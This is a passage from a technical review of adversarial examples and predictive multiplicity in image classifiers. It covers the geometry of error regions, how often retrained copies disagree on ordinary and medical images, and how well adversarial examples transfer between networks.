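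The conjecture could be restricted to the regions that attacks find around clear images. It would still be false if it meant that these regions have zero volume, but they could be extremely improbable, which is enough for the explanation. If two classifiers disagree only on a set with probability p, their generalization errors differ by at most p, because they give the same answers everywhere else. Theorem 1 is the case p = 0. If p were one in 10 million, 99.9% of test sets with 10,000 images would contain no image from the set.

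A region can be thick but improbable if natural images rarely fall in it. In Kindermans and Staats's task, restricting the attack to images that the task could produce removed 90% of the adversarial errors, and most of the remaining errors were close to the true border. This suggests that most adversarial examples lie off the data surface, where a region's thickness would not affect test error.

### Why random noise misses a thick region

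*A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) argues from the failure of random sampling that the "adversarial volume" must be very small, since otherwise a few samples of random noise would be enough to find an adversarial example. This is right about the share of noisy images that get a wrong label, but a small share doesn't show that the region is thin.

Suppose that an MNIST image is 1.5 away from a flat boundary and that everything on the far side gets a wrong label. The wrong region is then as thick as it could be, since it takes up all the space beyond the boundary. Now add independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to every pixel. The typical length of this noise is

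0.3 × √784 = 8.4

This is more than five times the distance to the boundary, but the noise spreads that length over 784 directions, and only one of them leads straight to the boundary. In that direction the noise has a standard deviation of just 0.3, so crossing takes a move of 1.5/0.3 = 5 standard deviations. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the probability of crossing is

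Φ(−5) ≈ 0.0000003

or about 3 in 10 million. A thousand random samples would almost certainly all get the correct label, while an attack that followed the gradient would reach the wrong region in a step of 1.5. (The example ignores the limits on pixel values.)

The effect becomes more extreme as the number of dimensions grows. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, prove a similar result for noise drawn evenly from a ball of radius δ. If a flat boundary is at distance ε in n dimensions, the probability of crossing it is at most

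½ × (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

For ε = 1.5 and δ = 8.4, the limit is about 1.5 in a million in 784 dimensions and below one in 10^21 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image.

High dimensions also weaken the argument that errors near every image require a separate crack for each one. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) summarises results on concentration of measure, the tendency of high-dimensional distributions to pack most of their points close to the edge of any sizeable set. Under such a distribution, one error region can be near most inputs. For example, in a 784-dimensional Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, a half-space that holds only 1% of the points is within 2.33 of half of them, although a typical point is 28 from the centre. Natural images may or may not be this concentrated.

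### How often noise causes errors

Noise can also directly test whether the cracks have volume. Gaussian noise has a density, so it would never hit a region without volume, however many samples one drew. In practice, it does hit regions with wrong labels, and how often it does so gives a rough idea of their shape.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, turned the flat-boundary calculation round. If noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel value causes errors at rate μ, a flat boundary must be at distance

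d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the predicted distance to the nearest error is 0.23. On CIFAR-10, the noise would have a length of 5.54, more than 20 times that distance. Ford and colleagues compared the prediction with the nearest errors that an attack could find, using several networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For most test images, the two distances were close. The prediction was least accurate for an adversarially trained network, whose boundaries were farther away than predicted from its errors on noisy images.

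One of their examples is a photograph of a panda. With added noise of length 31.4, the network labeled it a "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of samples. If the boundary were flat, that rate would put it at a distance of 0.246 from the original image, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. In a two-dimensional slice through the original and the two altered images, both errors lay in the same connected region, which had a nearly straight edge. But another attack made the network label the panda an "indri", a kind of lemur, at a distance of only 0.024. If the boundary were flat there, about 38% of the noisy images would fall beyond it. That part of the boundary must therefore curve away, unless the network made far more errors on the noisy images than the 0.1% labeled "poodle".

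Ford and colleagues also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which does not require a flat boundary. If an error set contains a fraction μ of the noisy images, with μ below one half, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). A half-space attains this bound.

If the errors lay in thin cracks, the median distance to an error would be far below this limit. With σ = 0.3 and μ = 1%, the median distance to a half-space of errors is 0.70. Parallel sheets of errors, each 0.002 thick and repeated every 0.2, would also contain 1% of the noisy images, but the median distance to the nearest sheet would be only about 0.05. For each test image, Ford and colleagues drew 1,000 noisy versions, attacked each one to find a nearby error, and took the median distance. In all five networks they studied, the medians were close to the limit.

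This is the best evidence in these experiments against a network full of cracks, at least at the scale of the noise. However, an attack can miss a nearby error, which makes the distance look too long. An adversarially trained MNIST network also didn't fit the flat-boundary picture, because it resisted small changes better but did no better in noise.

An older experiment by Szegedy and colleagues shows how badly the flat rule can fail when applied to averages. Their attack on a small MNIST network needed changes with an average length of about 1.6. By the flat rule, noise of 0.3 per pixel should then cause about 3 errors in 100 million, but it caused errors on 5% of the training digits. Part of the reason may be that digits differ in their distance from the boundary. A digit only 0.3 from a flat boundary would be mislabeled 16% of the time, and a few such digits can raise the average error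 rate a lot.

Sutton and colleagues avoided this problem by scaling the noise to each image. They trained small networks to separate pairs of classes, attacked each image and measured the shortest successful change. They then drew 2,000 random changes from balls 2, 5 and 10 times that size, and also tested two ready-made networks on ImageNet. The last three columns give the share of attackable test images that at least one random change misled:

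| Data | Images an attack misled | Noise up to 2 times as long | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pairs of classes | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), pairs of classes | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| German traffic signs, pairs of classes | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | not measured | not measured | 2.5% |
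| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.07% | not measured | not measured | 1.4% |

The figures for pairs of classes are medians over several pairs. They confirm that random noise is a poor way to find adversarial examples, but they don't match what a flat boundary would produce. If the boundary were flat, 2,000 random changes at 10 times the attack's length would cause errors on less than 0.02% of the CIFAR-10 images, but they caused errors on about 41%. On Fashion-MNIST, which has fewer dimensions, a flat boundary would have led to errors on more than 99% of the images, but the actual figure was 57%.

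The attack may have missed shorter routes on CIFAR-10, or the boundary may bend towards the image farther out. Even a slight bend matters because its effect adds up over hundreds of directions. In the MNIST example with the boundary at 1.5, an average curvature of 0.03 towards the image would raise the crossing rate from 3 in 10 million for a flat boundary to about 7%. The same curvature away from the image would make crossing rarer than 3 in 10 million. A noise error rate alone therefore gives a poor estimate of the distance to the boundary, although any rate above zero shows that the region has volume.

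### Connected regions

If adversarial examples lay in isolated cracks, every path from an adversarial image labeled "puma" to a photograph of a real puma would pass through a different label. In 2017, Fawzi and colleagues looked for paths that keep the same label throughout, using CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network. Their algorithm starts with the straight line between two images with the same label. If the label changes along the line, the algorithm moves the midpoint by the smallest change that restores the label, then repeats this process on each half until the whole path keeps one label.

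They tested 1,000 pairs of images of each of three kinds: two ordinary photographs, a photograph and an adversarial example, and a photograph and a random image altered to get the same label. The algorithm found a path between the two images every time. A random mixture of two photographs with the same label kept that label about 80% of the time, but mixtures of five or more usually did not. The regions were therefore connected but not convex.

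The paths to adversarial examples are evidence against isolated pockets. They do not rule out cracks inside a region, because a path can go round a crack. The algorithm also checks only sampled points along each path, so it could miss a very thin crack between them.

*Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) extends the method from paths to two-dimensional patches. In a simply connected region, any loop can shrink to a point without leaving the region. This is a stronger condition than being connected, but such a region can still contain low-dimensional cracks. An obstacle needs at least 782 dimensions to stop a loop from shrinking in 784-dimensional space, and the largest MNIST box in the 2022 paper has 440.

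Shu and colleagues also call the boundary "highly fractured". *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space* (2025) counts the separate connected regions in a low-dimensional slice of the input space, which is one way to measure this. The count correlates with the generalization gap, the difference between training and test performance. But a high count on a slice would not prove that the full boundary is fractured, since regions that are separate in the slice may join outside it.

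### The boundary in many directions

Fawzi and colleagues also measured how the boundary bends near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using two networks. It was almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in only a few. Many of the curved directions were shared across images. The 200 most important shared directions make up 6.5% of the input dimensions, so a random change has about 25% of its length within them, compared with 60% to 64% for adversarial changes. Adversarial examples therefore depend heavily on a limited set of directions, which may partly explain why they look low-dimensional.

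Paiton and colleagues applied their search for close boundaries to 100 CIFAR-10 images, with 50 directions for each. The boundary usually stayed close between these 50 axes too, and its distance grew slowly and smoothly as they added more axes. If the wrong labels lay in narrow spikes along the axes, most directions between the axes would miss them. For one image, the average distance across the 50-dimensional subspace was only 0.093. In some cases, though, the boundary was much farther away between the axes.

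The closeness extended beyond the best few directions. Steps of length 0.5 along any of the first ten directions reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 0%. A change of that length, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, would alter each color value by about 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. After adversarial training, accuracy with steps of the same length was 65.4% along the first direction and 87.2% along the tenth. Adversarial training also made the boundary flatter. Results were similar for a second, larger architecture, and the training method mattered much more than the architecture.

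Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are neither isolated nor the result of sharp spikes in the boundary. Their evidence is strong for the subspaces they tested, but they stopped at 50 directions, fewer than 2% of the 3,072 available, because testing more would have taken too much computation. The distance to a boundary also shows only where another label begins, not how far that label extends on the other side.

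On MNIST, most of the adversarial digits lay in a narrow space between the decision boundary and the limits of valid pixel values. Many pixels in a digit are already fully black or white, so even a small change can push them out of the valid range. In the six-dimensional subspaces of the ordinary network, about 90% of random directions left that range before reaching the boundary. These thin regions are the closest that these measurements come to the cracks of Shu and colleagues, who did most of their work on MNIST. However, the regions still have volume, and they are thin because the valid range ends there, not because the network's label changes back.

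### The space between two boundaries

These measurements of noise, connectedness and curvature describe one network's boundary at a time. An uncertainty region lies between the boundaries of different copies, and its shape depends on how far apart they are. Suppose two copies have flat, parallel boundaries at distances of 1.5 and 1.7 from an image. They disagree in a slab 0.2 thick that extends across the other 783 dimensions. Noise of 0.3 per pixel moves the image into the slab about 3 times in 10 million, almost as often as it moves the image across the nearer boundary. If the boundaries are tilted relative to each other, the slab becomes a wedge that widens with distance.

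Such a region would be thin in one direction and broad in all the others. A crack of the kind Shu and colleagues describe has some width in 60 or 400 directions and none in the rest. Their experiments are consistent with both shapes, because a box with most pixels fixed could lie inside either.

Attacking both copies from the same sampled image would help. If they disagree about the image, they will still disagree at least until one of them changes its label, so the distance from the image to the nearer of their two decision boundaries is the radius of a ball that lies entirely inside the uncertainty region. An attack gives only an upper bound on that radius, so proving a lower bound would require a verifier.

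## How often retrained networks disagree on ordinary inputs

For people who use a classifier, how often retrained copies disagree on unaltered inputs is a more practical concern than attacks, which push images into places that ordinary data rarely reach. The error rates of Shu and colleagues' MobileNets show only that two of the copies disagree on between 0.4% and 14.94% of the test photographs. The upper limit is the sum of the two copies' error rates, because at least one copy is wrong wherever they differ.

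Engineers call this disagreement churn, since it causes trouble when a company replaces a model with a retrained one. Researchers who worry that a random seed could decide who gets a loan or a diagnosis call it predictive multiplicity. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) found 80 papers that examined in depth the differences between equally good models, and about a third of them covered conflicting predictions.

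### Churn, ambiguity and discrepancy

Churn compares two models, f and g, on N test inputs. Banerjee, Cannon and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks*, define it as the share of inputs that get different hard labels:

C(f, g) = (number of inputs x with f(x) ≠ g(x)) / N

Pairwise disagreement is the average churn over all pairs in a group of models.

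The group needs a rule for membership, since nobody is surprised when a bad model disagrees with a good one. The usual rule is the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose loss L is within ε of the lowest loss, L*:

R_ε = {f : L(f) ≤ L* + ε}

The Rashomon set is named after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. It contains every model whose loss is within ε of the best model's. For example, if the loss is the error rate and ε is 0.01, a best error of 13% means that the set contains every model with an error of up to 14%. Nobody can list all such networks, so researchers train a pool and keep those whose loss is low enough.

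Marx, Calmon and Ustun introduced two further measures in 2020. Both start from a reference model f₀ in the set, such as the one a hospital already uses:

Ambiguity = (number of inputs x where some f in R_ε has f(x) ≠ f₀(x)) / N

Discrepancy = the largest C(f, f₀) over all f in R_ε

Ambiguity is the number of patients whose label could have been different if the hospital had picked another good model. Discrepancy is the largest number of labels that could change if the hospital replaced its model with a single one of those alternatives.

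*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) and *Data as a Lever* (Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi, 2026) drop the reference model f₀ and count an input as ambiguous if any two models in the set disagree on it. This gives the same result as comparing each model with f₀, as long as f₀ belongs to the set, because when two models label an input differently, at least one of them disagrees with f₀. For a set of retrained copies, ambiguity is therefore the share of test inputs that lie in an uncertainty region in the strict sense.

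### Five models and ten inputs

Suppose five models each label ten handwritten digits, a to j, as "4" or "9":

| | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h | i | j |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| M1 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| M2 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| M3 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| M4 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
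| M5 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 9 |

Each model gets seven digits right, so all five belong to the same Rashomon set for any ε. With M1 as the reference, the measures change as follows when the other models join one at a time:

| Models compared | Ambiguity | Pairwise disagreement | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 and M2 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| M1 to M3 | 50% | 33% | 40% |
| M1 to M4 | 60% | 30% | 40% |
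| M1 to M5 | 70% | 28% | 40% |

Ambiguity rises because each new model makes one mistake that no earlier model made. Pairwise disagreement falls because M3, M4 and M5 resemble M1 and each other more than M2 resembles any of them. Discrepancy stays equal to the churn between M1 and M2. Adding models to the set can never shrink ambiguity or the uncertainty region.

None of the three measures registers digit a, which every model gets wrong in the same way.

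### Decision regions that look alike

Early work on retrained networks emphasised their similarities. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (2022), Somepalli and colleagues addressed the question largely by visualising decision regions. According to Eaton, Goel and colleagues in *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026), Somepalli's group observed that independently trained networks often have similar regions, despite the networks' complexity.

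Networks with similar regions can still disagree on many inputs. In the threshold example, boundaries at 0.50 and 0.52 would look almost identical in a plot, but they give different labels to 2% of inputs, or 200 in a test set of 10,000. Measuring disagreement requires counting the inputs that get different labels, and recent studies have done this for large pools of networks.

### Which part of the seed matters

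A seed can set the initial weights, the order of the training batches and the pattern of dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. To separate these three sources of variation, Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 networks in which only one source varied, along with pools in which all three did. They repeated this for five datasets and four batch sizes, training about 8,000 networks in all. They used small fully connected networks for three datasets of tabular measurements, including recordings of spoken letters, and ResNet-20, a convolutional network, for CIFAR-10 and the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST. The Rashomon sets contained the networks whose accuracy was close to the best in their pool, with cutoffs ranging from 0.1 to 3 percentage points.

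On the tabular data, the initial weights mattered most. For spoken letters, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.6 to 1.8 points when only the initial weights varied, compared with 0.9 to 1.2 when only the batch order varied. The wider spread left fewer networks close to the best one, yet these smaller sets generally had higher ambiguity. Their size can't explain the higher ambiguity, since removing models never raises it. Varying everything gave much the same results as varying only the initial weights.

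On the image datasets, the different sources had similar effects, especially on Fashion-MNIST, so it was less clear which mattered most. Ambiguity reached about 50% on CIFAR-10, where the average network mislabelled about 14% of the test images. It was typically below 20% on Fashion-MNIST, where the average error was about 7%. Apicella and colleagues conclude that initialisation is the most influential source overall, but their results support this much better for tabular data than for images. The results also can't separate the effect of the data from that of the architecture, because each kind of data had its own kind of network.

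The 50% figure describes a pool of up to 100 networks, so it can be much higher than the 14% error rate. Two networks that are each wrong 14% of the time can disagree on at most 28% of inputs.

The pools that varied only batch order or dropout shared one set of initial weights. They therefore measure how much networks trained from those weights can differ, and other initial weights might have produced a different result.

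An earlier experiment by Banerjee and colleagues is another reason for caution about initialisation. They trained pools of 100 small convolutional networks on two classes of CIFAR-10 and compared the distributions of logit gaps. After two passes through the training data, varying the initial weights had made less difference than any other source of variation. After 50 passes, the differences between sources had shrunk. The experiment measured logit gaps rather than labels, so it does not contradict the tabular results, but it suggests that the ranking of sources depends on how long training lasts. Ly and Gong's finding that a one-bit change in the weights can redirect training is consistent with this, since almost any small difference may be enough to separate two runs.

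Copies that agree on a label may still reach it differently. Apicella and colleagues compared pairs of networks that gave the same label, using four methods that estimate how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. On tabular data, the networks shared the fewest important features when their initial weights differed. These estimates are an imperfect guide to what a network computes, but they are a reason not to treat agreement between copies as independent confirmation.

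### Fifty copies and one patient

In medicine, a different label can lead to a different treatment. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained networks on five kinds of medical image: abdominal CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasounds, X-rays and OCT scans, which use light to image layers of tissue. Their main experiment trained 50 copies of each of four architectures on each dataset, for a total of 1,000 networks. All copies of an architecture started from the same ImageNet-trained network and differed only in the random starting weights of a new last layer.

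Even this small difference changed many diagnoses. The share of images on which any of the 50 copies disagreed ranged from 1.2% for blood cells with the ConvNeXt architecture to 50% for breast ultrasounds with EfficientNetB2. Retraining in practice would usually change the batch order as well, so these figures may understate how often retrained networks disagree.

Picking the copy with the best validation score would not have resolved the disagreement, because copies that did well on the validation images often did worse on the test images, and vice versa. Lockfisch and colleagues also tested each copy against the best one for the same dataset and architecture, and found only two that were significantly worse.

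The remaining copies may not all be "equally valid". In one ultrasound group, accuracies differed by as much as 16 percentage points, yet the test found no significant difference. A test can miss a gap that large only when there are few images, so some of those copies may really be worse. Either way, the hospital cannot tell from its data which copy, if any, is better.

### Where the disagreements fall

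Disagreement is usually uneven. In several of Apicella and colleagues' datasets, the networks agreed on most inputs and repeatedly disagreed on a small group. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, the disagreements were spread over more of the test set. Lockfisch and colleagues found that disagreements were concentrated on images that many networks got wrong. This is partly true by definition, because if only 30 of 50 networks classify an image correctly, the other 20 must disagree with them.

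There is a good reason to expect these inputs to be close to a boundary. Wherever two copies disagree, at least one is wrong, and Mickisch and colleagues found that misclassified images were closer to the boundary on average. A more direct test comes from Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*. For two classes, they give each input x the score

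c(x) = |p̄(x) − ½| − average of |p_k(x) − p_k(v)|

Here p_k(x) is the probability model k assigns to the positive class, and p̄(x) is the average over the models. The points v are random neighbours at a fixed small distance from x. The first term is the ensemble margin, the distance of the average probability from 0.5. The second measures how much the individual models' probabilities change near x. If the average probability is 0.8 and the models' probabilities typically change by 0.05 nearby, the score is 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25. If they typically change by 0.25, the score is 0.05.

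Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned language models on two text tasks and two tabular ones, and kept 100 good fine-tuned models for each combination of language model and task. They drew the neighbours in the embedding space, which represents inputs as lists of numbers. They checked whether scores from one, five or ten models predicted disagreement among all 100. The score predicted disagreement better than either of its terms alone, and using five models was clearly better than using one. When the task was to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, inputs with almost no disagreement scored above 0.4, close to the maximum of 0.5.

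This is good evidence that disagreement is concentrated where the average output is close to a tie, but averaging itself produces part of the relationship. If one model gives a probability of 0.99 and another gives 0.01, the average is 0.5 even though neither model's output is near 0.5. Scores from a single model avoid this problem, but they were less informative.

Disagreements probably gather near the boundary, though none of these experiments measured boundary distance in the input space. Researchers could settle this for images by running DeepFool on one copy's test images and comparing the distances with the disagreement rate among other copies. If the disagreements do lie near the boundary, the CIFAR-10 results suggest that a large share of ordinary photographs also lies near it.

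### Larger and more accurate networks

Accuracy limits how often copies can disagree. Two copies that are each wrong on 1% of inputs can disagree on at most 2%, and in well-calibrated groups of copies the expected disagreement roughly equals the error rate. The effect of network size is harder to predict, because a larger network can have more intricate boundaries, which give its copies more ways to differ, but it may also be more accurate.

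Lockfisch and colleagues compared 50 copies each of EfficientNetB0, with 5.3 million parameters, and EfficientNetB4, with 19.5 million:

| Images | Accuracy, smaller network | Accuracy, larger network | Change in the share with unanimous labels | Share that switched between unanimous and split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 99.0% | 99.1% | −0.6 points | 1.9% |
| Abdominal CT | 95.2% | 95.9% | −0.6 points | 5.4% |
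| OCT | 86.7% | 91.1% | +9.9 points | 14.3% |
| X-ray | 83.0% | 82.8% | +0.1 points | 5.2% |
| Breast ultrasound | 84.7% | 89.1% | +12.8 points | 30.8% |

Agreement rose substantially on the two datasets where accuracy rose by 4.4 points, and hardly changed on the others. Lockfisch and colleagues conclude that larger networks disagree less when they are also more accurate. The CT scans are a small exception, since accuracy rose but unanimity fell.

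The last column matters to individual patients. On the X-rays, the larger network left the total number of images with split labels almost unchanged, but 5.2% of the images moved between unanimous and split labels, so upgrading the network mostly changed which patients had an unstable diagnosis.

### Anchoring

Eaton and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for larger networks to agree more. Their technique, called anchoring, is a method of proof and does not change how anyone trains a network. It applies to numerical outputs, such as probabilities, and measures disagreement as the average squared difference between two models:

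D(f₁, f₂) = E[(f₁(x) − f₂(x))²]

Let f̄ be the average of the two models and MSE the mean squared error. Then

D(f₁, f₂) = 2 × (MSE(f₁) + MSE(f₂) − 2 × MSE(f̄))

For example, suppose the correct output is 1 and the models give 0.6 and 0.8. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, while their average, 0.7, has a squared error of 0.09. The formula gives 2 × (0.16 + 0.04 − 0.18) = 0.04, which is the square of the difference between the outputs, 0.2. Two models can differ a lot only if averaging their outputs would reduce the error a lot.

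The next step limits how much averaging can help. Two networks with n neurons each, placed side by side, form one network with 2n neurons that can output their average. The average therefore can't beat the best network of size 2n. Let R(n) be the lowest error that any network of size n can reach, and suppose both networks come within e of it. Then

D(f₁, f₂) ≤ 4 × (R(n) − R(2n) + e)

If doubling the size would lower the best error from 0.100 to 0.095, and e is 0.001, then D is at most 0.024, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.15 between the two outputs. The practical advice is to keep doubling the size until the error stops falling much. Progress may be slow, because error typically falls as a power of network size, with exponents between 0.05 and 0.5, as Eaton and colleagues note. If e is negligible, each doubling lowers the limit on D by 3% to 29%.

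The proof assumes that training gets close to the best possible network of a given size, which is hard to check. It also doesn't establish that hard labels agree, since two networks can give an input nearly equal probabilities that fall on opposite sides of the decision boundary.

### Less disagreement without fewer errors

The simplest way to eliminate disagreement is to fix every source of randomness. All copies are then identical and make exactly the same mistakes.

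Averaging the outputs of several copies is more useful because it removes some errors. Suppose a single copy has a mean squared error of 0.10, of which 0.08 is common to all copies and 0.02 is random variation between seeds. Averaging ten independent copies cuts the random part to 0.002. Two such averages disagree a tenth as much as two single copies, but the error falls only from 0.10 to 0.082. In the table of ten digits, a majority vote of the five models gets eight right instead of seven. It still gets digits a and j wrong, and four of the five models make the same mistake on j.

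Even large groups of models share some mistakes. On the sentence-comparison task, Banerjee and colleagues used a low consistency score as a warning that a prediction might be wrong. At their chosen threshold, a single model's score missed about 40% of its errors. With all 100 models, the score still missed about 15% of the ensemble's errors.

Making a problem harder can reduce disagreement. Ganesh and colleagues keep the error limit for a "good" model fixed and replace one training example with another that every good model finds at least as hard. Some models may then exceed the limit and drop out of the Rashomon set (the set of good models), and none can join it. Ambiguity therefore stays the same or falls, although the classes overlap at least as much as before. Ganesh and colleagues prove this only for a change to one example and conjecture that the pattern holds for larger changes.

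More disagreement between retrained networks is sometimes an improvement. When Lockfisch and colleagues moved to the larger network, copies trained from different seeds disagreed on some images that every small copy had mislabelled in the same way. Comparing copies could then reveal these mistakes, which it could not do while every copy gave the same wrong label.

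## What the regions explain about adversarial examples

According to Shu and colleagues, comparing retrained copies of a classifier can expose an adversarial example in an uncertainty region, but not one in a transferable adversarial region, because all the copies make the same mistake there.

Applied to single images, this division covers every case by definition, so no experiment could refute it. But experiments can measure how many adversarial examples another copy would expose, which depends on how well the examples transfer between copies. Exposing an example doesn't correct its classification, since copies that give different labels may all be wrong.

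In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) attribute the mistakes that only one copy of a network makes to that copy's random initial weights, which still shape its decision boundary where training examples are scarce.

### The early measurements

Shu and colleagues write that transfer "is not universal", contrary to three earlier papers. The first of these is by Szegedy and colleagues, who trained small networks on halves of the MNIST training set, found the shortest change that fooled each network on each test digit, and tried the altered digits on the other networks. They then stretched the changes from an average L2 length of about 1.7 to 2.8. The table gives the second network's error rate, with one figure for each direction of transfer:

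| Networks compared | Shortest changes | Stretched changes |
|---|---|---|
| Different sizes, same training digits | 26% and 6% | 98% and 96% |
| Same size, no training digits in common | 6% and 8% | 43% and 27% |

Random noise of either length caused errors on only 2% to 3% of the digits. The shortest changes therefore transferred a little better than noise, and slightly longer changes in the same directions transferred much better.

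In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained twelve copies of one network on MNIST, changing only the random seed, and combined them into an ensemble. They then used the fast gradient sign method to change each pixel by 0.25, which gave a change of total length about 7 per image. The ensemble mislabelled 91.1% of the images when they attacked all of it, and 87.9% when they attacked only one member.

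"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that deep networks behave much like linear classifiers, and that linear classifiers trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a direction that fools one network should fool others. The paper tests this by comparing a deep network with a simple linear classifier. When both mislabelled an altered digit, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

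Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted how many directions two networks share. For each digit, they looked for changes of length 5 or less, all at right angles to one another, that fooled a first network. They then tried the same changes on a second network with a different architecture. The last two columns show how often random mixtures of the successful directions fooled each network:

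| Networks | Directions that fooled the first | Directions that also fooled the second | Mixtures that fooled the first | Mixtures that fooled the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

Tramèr and colleagues describe the shared errors of the fully connected networks as a 25-dimensional space, but this number depends on the length they allowed. If a flat boundary is at distance d, the number of perpendicular changes of length ε that can reach it is at most

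ε² / d²

rounded down, and never more than the number of pixels. For d = 0.75 and ε = 5, the limit is 44. Doubling the length raises it to 177, although the region beyond the boundary has 784 dimensions in both cases. The count measures how far an attack can reach, so it is not evidence that the region itself has only 25 dimensions.

### Whether the results conflict

Shu and colleagues contradict a stronger claim than the three earlier papers made, since none of those papers claimed that every adversarial example transfers. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that "a relatively large fraction" do, and their table includes transfer rates as low as 2%. Tramèr and colleagues built a case where transfer fails by adding to images of 3s and 7s a pattern that a quadratic classifier could use but a linear one could not. Both classifiers were still easy to fool, but the changes that fooled one did not fool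 the other.

How well an attack transfers depends largely on where it stops. Tramèr and colleagues found that the boundary of a fully connected network was on average 1.64 from a digit in the adversarial direction, and that a second network's boundary was about 0.32 from the first. An attack that stops just past the first boundary often lands between the two, where the networks disagree. A step of length 5 usually crosses both boundaries.

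Katzir and Elovici tested the first situation by training 100 target copies that differed from the attacked network only in their initial weights. They used an attack that stays very close to the attacked network's boundary. On average, an adversarial example misled 8% of the copies on MNIST and 36% on CIFAR-10. By contrast, *TREND* reports that an average of 8,166 adversarial images transferred between copies of a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, whose test set has 10,000 images. The two studies also used different architectures, so the attack may not explain the whole gap.

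Distance from the clean image cannot explain everything Shu and colleagues found. Their original FGSM images of the digit 1 were farther from the clean image than their NewtonFool images. Yet none of the other nine copies mislabelled any of the FGSM images, while all nine mislabelled most of the NewtonFool images. The share of Pointwise images mislabelled ranged from 1% to 55% across the copies.

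How well an adversarial example transfers also depends on the starting image. In Katzir and Elovici's MNIST experiment, the share of copies that misclassified an example had a standard deviation of 0.02 among examples made from the same digit, but 0.18 across all examples. A digit whose adversarial examples hardly transfer is therefore not unusual, and Shu and colleagues' results for their digit 1 may not hold for other digits.

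### What makes an example transfer

Recent work confirms that transfer varies widely. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than 100 attacks and compared them under the same conditions. They attacked ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, changing each colour value by at most 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, and tested the results on networks with other architectures:

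| Attack | ResNet-50 (attacked) | VGG-16 | ViT, a vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| Basic iterative attack | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| GRA, designed to transfer | 97.5% | 84.6% | 46.3% |

The basic iterative attack fooled the attacked network almost every time but transferred to other networks less well than a single-step attack. One likely reason is that repeated steps follow details of the boundary that other networks don't share. It was usually harder to make other networks predict a chosen wrong label. One targeted attack succeeded on every image against ResNet-50 but on only 6.2% against VGG-16.

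*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) offers an explanation of adversarial examples that also covers how attacks transfer between networks trained with different seeds. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap, and an attack can use the overlap to push an input towards the wrong class. When all the features in the data were correlated, networks with different seeds arranged them in similar ways and 98% of attacks transferred. The rate fell to 33% when features were correlated only in pairs, and to 5% when they were uncorrelated. This fits Katzir and Elovici's account, in which copies of a network share weaknesses where the data determine what they learn, but not where it depends on the seed.

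The effect of adversarial training is less clear. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) found that training against strong attacks reduced transfer between networks. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found weak transfer among ordinary classifiers and stronger transfer among adversarially trained ones, even across architectures. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also found that adversarially trained networks share weaknesses, and attributed this to their reliance on the same meaningful parts of an object.

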